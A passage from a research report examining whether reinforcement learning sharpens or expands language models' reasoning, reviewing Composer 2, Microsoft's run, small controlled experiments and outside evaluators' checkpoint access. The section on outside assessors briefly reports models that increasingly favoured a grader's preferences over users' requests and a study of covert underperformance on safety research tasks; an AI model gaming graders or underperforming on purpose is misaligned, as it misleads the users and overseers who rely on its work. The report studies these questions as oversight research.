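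This supports Cursor's decision to spend heavily on continued pretraining, but it doesn't distinguish between the sharpening and expansion accounts. A better base model could produce more correct solutions for reinforcement learning to make more frequent, or it could have more component skills for reinforcement learning to combine. The experiment compares final rewards, so a version with a lower loss may have started with a higher reward and gained no more than the others. Because every run had the same number of steps, a version that ended with a lower reward might have caught up with more training. Plotting each version's starting reward and later progress would show which of these happened.

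The result may not hold more widely, because it comes from one model with only three amounts of pretraining. Developers normally shrink the size of each update almost to zero by the end of pretraining, which tends to lower the loss. Microsoft stopped shrinking the updates at a tenth of their largest size because that gave better results after reinforcement learning. It says that finding measurements during pretraining that reliably predict later performance is still an open problem.

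### How far the two reports count against sharpening

Microsoft's run shows that reinforcement learning can produce a strong reasoning model at this scale without a reasoning model as a teacher. R1-Zero had already shown this, but Microsoft took more care to keep AI-written text out of pretraining. Its result therefore weakens the suggestion that reinforcement learning only brings out reasoning the model absorbed from other AI systems. Reinforcement learning may still only bring out reasoning the model absorbed from people, which would also be sharpening.

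Composer 2 provides some evidence for expansion, in a model many times the size of those in most published tests. Its best-of-K curve rose, whereas a flat or falling curve would have supported the sharpening account. The rise therefore counts against the view that reinforcement learning always reduces coverage as it improves reliability. Without the value of K, the curve can't show that Composer 2 solves tasks its starting checkpoint would fail in hundreds of attempts.

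Both companies also chose what to publish. Cursor presents its chart as a contrast with research on sharpening, and a company that found a flat curve might have left the chart out. One published rise is therefore weak evidence of how often other developers see the same thing. Microsoft drew 128 answers to each training problem, so it has the records to calculate pass@128 on those problems, but it doesn't report the result.

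Outsiders can't repeat either run. Microsoft doesn't disclose its full list of datasets, and Cursor trained on private tasks in its own software. Anyone with enough hardware can sample Kimi K2.5, but to check Cursor's result they would need the checkpoint Cursor made from it. Cursor could make its evidence much stronger just by publishing the value of K, the scores at both ends of the run, and the same curves at several larger values of K.

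### What outside assessors can see

A company could also let outsiders test its checkpoints without releasing them. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

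The published terms cover parts of the training process but do not clearly include a model from before reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months assessing models "throughout training", under "scoped rules of access". One of their questions is whether training encourages models to undermine human control. They would probably need several checkpoints from one run to answer it, but OpenAI can limit which ones they see.

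Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access for its staff to a handful of models, including their full chains of thought, and to many transcripts from earlier training runs. The terms don't mention earlier checkpoints. Transcripts could show how a model's reasoning changed during training, but an assessor can't use them to draw a thousand new answers from the starting model.

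Transluce says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but agrees that they fall short of that promise. Apollo Research and Transluce also describe work on alignment, including deception and reward hacking, not on whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability.

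OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Access has varied between assessors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a comparison with pre-release checkpoints, while METR (2026) lists only the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. An early checkpoint may already have been through most of its reinforcement learning, so it might not serve as a starting point for the test.

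Apollo Research and OpenAI have also followed models during reinforcement learning, and found that the models could increasingly favour what a grader preferred over what users had asked for. Researchers could use the same series of checkpoints to measure pass@k, if it went back far enough. Even with full access, they may not be able to identify which part of training caused a change. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) traced a change in a model's behaviour to reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause.

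Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot, so it could ask for a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. It plans to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. But its agreement forbids publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would presumably include a checkpoint that OpenAI never released.

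## Small-scale experiments that stand in for the missing large one

Outsiders can't get the starting checkpoints of most leading models, but they can train a small model from scratch, save it at every stage, and know all the text and tasks it was trained on. The most tightly controlled experiment uses models with 100 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth the size of Kimi K2.5, so it is hard to know which of its results apply to large models.

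### Practising at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic problems from graphs of linked quantities. A problem states some quantities, such as the number of lions in a zoo, and the model works out others from them until it reaches the one in the question. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the same graph can become a story about a zoo, a group of schools or a film festival. (Xiang Yue did not work on the Tsinghua study by Yue and colleagues.)

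The design can test whether a model generalises to problems longer than those in pretraining and to familiar arithmetic in an unfamiliar story. It also lets a program check every step. An answer counted as correct only if all its steps were right, so lucky guesses could not inflate pass@k.

To test longer problems, the team pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO four times from that model, each time on about 200,000 problems of a different difficulty. Problems in the easiest set had at most 10 operations, and those in the other sets had 9 to 12, 11 to 14 and 17 to 20.

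On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. When the practice problems were too easy or too hard, the reward stopped rising during training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the model's "edge of competence", where it fails often but not always. They think this explains why published results conflict, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code that pretraining had already covered well.

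The result for short problems is weak evidence of sharpening, because the pretrained model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts and pass@128 could hardly rise. The result for problems with 15 to 20 operations is more informative. The pretrained model almost never solved these, and the most successful run trained only on shorter ones, so the model could not have been repeating solutions that training had rewarded.

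More reliable steps could still explain the gain, as in the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues. If a problem takes 18 independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 60% to 75% increases the chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts from 1.3% to about 51%. That increase is as large as the one the team measured.

### What pretraining has to supply

The tests with unfamiliar stories measured how much pretraining on a setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can help. Most pretraining problems were about zoos, and the team varied how many were about schools.

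| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None or 0.1%, with two operations each | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, with two operations each | 50% | Success on problems with up to 20 operations |
| 1%, with two operations each | None or 1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, with two operations each | 10% | pass@128 rose by more than 76 points |
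| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations each | None | Substantial transfer |

The model could learn to solve long school problems through reinforcement learning only when its pretraining included a few simple ones. But 1% isn't a general threshold, since 0.1% was enough in the last row, where the examples covered the full range of lengths.

The threshold is also hard to translate to larger models, because the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of examples matters. One per cent of this pretraining run is 100 million tokens. For the largest K2 model, one per cent would be 151 billion tokens, and 100 million tokens would be less than a thousandth of a per cent of the pretraining data.

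The team also varied the share of harder problems in pretraining while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. More hard problems always produced a better final model. But reinforcement learning added most when hard problems made up 20% of pretraining, and less when pretraining covered them more thoroughly. At 20%, it added more than 22 points of pass@128 on the longest problems. These measurements show the same interaction as the invented scores for Qwen3-235B.

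To compare mid-training with reinforcement learning, the team converted both to the same unit of computing. Ordinary training on one token takes about 6 calculations per parameter. Reinforcement learning takes about 10: 2 to write the token, 2 to run the reference copy of the model and 6 to update the weights. A run with N problems, r answers to each and L tokens per answer therefore costs as much as ordinary training on

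(10/6) × N × r × L tokens

With the same amount of computing power, mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the longest problems. A lot of mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while the longest problems needed more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems at budgets of 8.4 billion tokens and above.

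### Fine-tuning as the cause of sharpening

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) used more realistic text, pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics and other material. They applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, although these figures exclude some runs at that stage that failed.

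Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the same checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They attribute the limit on exploration to fine-tuning, and conclude that sharpening is a side effect of the usual order of training, fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

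That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' main comparison also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, and the base models still overtook the trained versions at large k. The number of attempts may explain the difference, because sharpening alone can raise pass@32. It can also raise Composer 2's best-of-K score if K is small.

The team also pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text. It scored higher on the MATH benchmark than the smaller model both before and after reinforcement learning, but its score improved no more than the smaller model's. Training the smaller model on another 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text did increase its gain from reinforcement learning. Both models are small, but the results suggest that a larger model benefits more from reinforcement learning only if its training data also suits the task.

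### Reaching the score without reinforcement learning

If a base model can match its trained version's score with no further training, reinforcement learning was not necessary for that score. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this by changing how they sampled answers from the base model. They aimed to sample each complete answer in proportion to p⁴, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. An answer twice as probable as another would then be sampled 16 times as often as the other.

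Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model starts a solution with step A 40% of the time and step B 60% of the time. Step A leads to one answer, and step B leads to three equally likely ones. If we square the probabilities at each choice, as a temperature of 0.5 does, the model starts with B 69% of the time. If we square the probabilities of complete answers instead, it starts with A 57% of the time, because the one answer through A (40%) is more probable than any answer through B (20% each).

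A program can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du used a standard approximation called Metropolis–Hastings sampling. The model writes part of an answer, and the program picks a random point from which the model rewrites it. The program keeps the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)⁴ × q(old | new)] / [p(old)⁴ × q(new | old)])

where q is the probability of producing one version by rewriting the other. It tries ten rewrites for each block of 192 tokens, and the whole process generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

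On MATH500, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%. GRPO raised it to 78.5%, so the method achieved 87% of GRPO's gain. Its coverage at large k matched the base model's. The method uses no reward and no training, so the correct solutions could only have come from the base model.

But lowering the temperature alone had already raised the base model to 69.0%, closing two thirds of the gap. The trained model was also fairly easy to match. Its training problems came from the MATH training set, and its answers averaged only 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model and many times more for R1-Zero.

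Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the same method on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500, the method raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. They sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which probably accounts for part of the difference from Karan and Du's result. On AIME problems, the method brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The method may fail on long solutions because it has to search far more possible rewrites.

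Zhang, Lu and colleagues then used the trained model to replace some of the base model's tokens. Both models predicted the next token from the same unfinished answer, and the program used the trained model's prediction wherever their most likely tokens differed. The base model wrote the other 96% of the text. On 120 AIME problems, this raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, alone raised it to 13.2%.

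### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, worked on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They built a hybrid in four steps:

1. They had a reasoning model write solutions and sorted its sentences into 5 to 15 types according to the activations. Examples of such types are checking a result and abandoning an approach.
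2. For each type, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations.
3. While the base model wrote an answer, the reasoning model read along. Where the two preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which type of step was due.
4. The program added the matching vector, and the base model chose the token.

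For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. For four distilled models, it closed 11%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Hu and colleagues cite a study of models' internal circuits with a similar result. In that study, distillation created a group of new attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, while GRPO activated far fewer.

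The average doesn't show how much the results differed between small and large models. On MATH500, the hybrid closed 95% of the gap for the model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 60% for the one with 32 billion, so someone who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that almost nothing was missing. Reinforcement learning had also improved the larger model much more, from 61.1% to 95.8%, while the hybrid reached only 81.8% at that size. The remaining 14 points could be something new that the model learned, or steps that a few vectors can't represent.

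| Method | Help from the trained model | Base model and test | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | None | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 67% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | None | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 87% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | None | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 18% |
| Opening with "Alright" | One word | Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME | 35% |
| Replacing tokens | About 4% of tokens | Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME | 90.5% |
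| Steering | When to use which behaviour | Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 60% |

On long or difficult problems, the methods that work best need the trained model to run alongside the base model. An AIME answer with replaced tokens averages about 6,200 tokens, and the trained model supplies roughly 250 of them, which may be the ones that matter. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the base model's most likely token at similar points instead, pass@1 reached only 14.7%. The base model's ability to continue from a good token therefore doesn't show that it would have produced that token itself.

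Equal average accuracy doesn't prove equal reasoning either. The token-replacement method had almost the same average accuracy (pass@1) on AIME as the trained model, but within 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%.

### Forecasting from the base model

*Primitives and Paths* proposes predicting what reinforcement learning will do to a model by measuring how often the model already produces a complete correct solution, and whether it can carry out each component skill when told which one to use. If the model does well on both, reinforcement learning should mostly sharpen its existing abilities. If it has the skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning could expand what it can do, provided that training finds some successes to reward. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first.

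The paper tests this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Each problem combines them in a sequence of two to four steps. All the models below had mastered both operations separately, and some had also trained on worked examples of combinations.

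| Model | Worked combinations | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

Mastering the two operations was not enough for either Qwen model. After 100 worked combinations, reinforcement learning raised both of Qwen3's scores substantially. After 300, its pass@64 score had less room to improve, and most of the gain was in reliability.

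Before reinforcement learning, Gemma solved none of the 150 test problems, yet it still improved. This appears to contradict the forecast, but Gemma had also solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems within 64 attempts each, roughly one success in 20,000 attempts. At that rate, a test of 9,600 attempts would produce no successes about 64% of the time. A forecaster can therefore miss rare successes that will occur and be reinforced during training, which involves many more attempts.

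The second measurement was less useful. Some models had learned the addition operation only from 300 worked combinations and failed almost every time when asked to do it alone. Reinforcement learning still raised their pass@1 from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. The paper says it has not shown that testing component skills improves the forecast. Bansal and colleagues also found that a base model's pass@k tracked its score after reinforcement learning, so the number of complete solutions is the better-supported predictor.

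### From 7 to 32 billion parameters

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the open OLMo 2 family at three sizes. At each size, one version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. LUMOS mainly studies factual knowledge, but it includes these scores on GSM8K's test questions.

| Parameters | Fine-tuned, pass@1 | After reinforcement learning, pass@1 | Fine-tuned, pass@8 | After reinforcement learning, pass@8 |
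|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17.8% | 74.3% | 69.1% | 94.3% |
| 13 billion | 64.9% | 81.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| 32 billion | 75.6% | 87.6% | 96.3% | 96.5% |

The lead shrinks from 56.5 points to 12 at pass@1 and almost disappears at pass@8. Ye and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds real reasoning ability in small models but only makes large ones more efficient.

The scores don't support such a strong conclusion. A model that solves 96% of GSM8K within eight attempts has little room to improve. Reinforcement learning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 13 for the 7-billion-parameter model and by about 2.3 for each of the two larger models, so the trend depends on the smallest model.

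That model's starting score looks unreliable. If it had a 17.8% chance of answering each question correctly, its pass@8 would be 79%, not far above the actual 69%. So its failures were spread over most questions rather than concentrated on hard ones, possibly because it often formatted its answers badly. It also scored only 21.5% on questions from its own training data. The OLMo 2 recipe also includes a round of preference tuning between the two versions, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning.

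*Olmo 3* allows a better comparison because the Allen Institute released the 32-billion-parameter model's checkpoints from after fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The institute reports gains at each stage. A tester can sample the checkpoints from just before and after reinforcement learning as often as the budget allows, and this comparison meets all three conditions for a clean test. The institute also continued the model's reinforcement learning and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, so a tester can compare two amounts of reinforcement learning.

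These checkpoints can't show what reinforcement learning does without prior reasoning examples, because Olmo's mid-training and fine-tuning both included chains of thought. The institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model only at 7 billion parameters. But it published all the training data and removed problems from the reinforcement learning set that overlapped with earlier training. Outsiders can't remove such overlap for Qwen.

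The K2 Team's release is just as open, at about 375 billion parameters, so a stage-by-stage test well above 32 billion parameters is possible with open models, although it would cost much more than the small experiments. Microsoft has described the training of its even larger MAI-Thinking-1 but has not offered matching checkpoints to sample.

### What has to carry over

The results of small experiments apply to frontier models only if the frontier models' training data leaves similar gaps. Zhang, Neubig and Yue knew that their model had never seen a problem with 11 operations. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, often including worked solutions and chains of thought, and outsiders can't tell where that coverage ends. Such broad data probably leaves less for reinforcement learning to add on contest mathematics, but it also supplies more component skills that reinforcement learning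 could combine on unusual tasks.

Exploration would also have to be similar, but the published runs differ widely. Zhang, Neubig and Yue drew 6 answers per problem, DeepSeek drew 16 for R1-Zero, and Microsoft drew 128. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, groups of these sizes have a 6%, 15% and 72% chance of containing at least one success. Larger groups could let a model learn from problems that were out of reach in the small experiment. However, Bansal and colleagues found that drawing more answers per problem did not change the final result for their 1-billion-parameter model.

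The small experiment also used far more reinforcement learning relative to pretraining than the best-documented large one, DeepSeek's R1-Zero. By Zhang, Neubig and Yue's own conversion, their main runs used as much computing as 4.2 billion tokens of ordinary training, or 42% of the computing used for pretraining. DeepSeek spent $202,000 on R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, about 4% of the $5.576 million that *Olmo 3* quotes for training DeepSeek-V3. Leading companies have since increased this ratio, but they haven't published figures that would show whether it is now close to 42%.

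Even if all three matched, model size might still matter. DeepSeek found that pure reinforcement learning did little for its general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and much more for larger ones, whereas Bansal and colleagues saw large gains in a 1-billion-parameter model on easier problems. Models of any size probably need some initial success, because of how GRPO works. Figures such as 1% exposure or a 42-point gain depend on the small experiment's data and budget.
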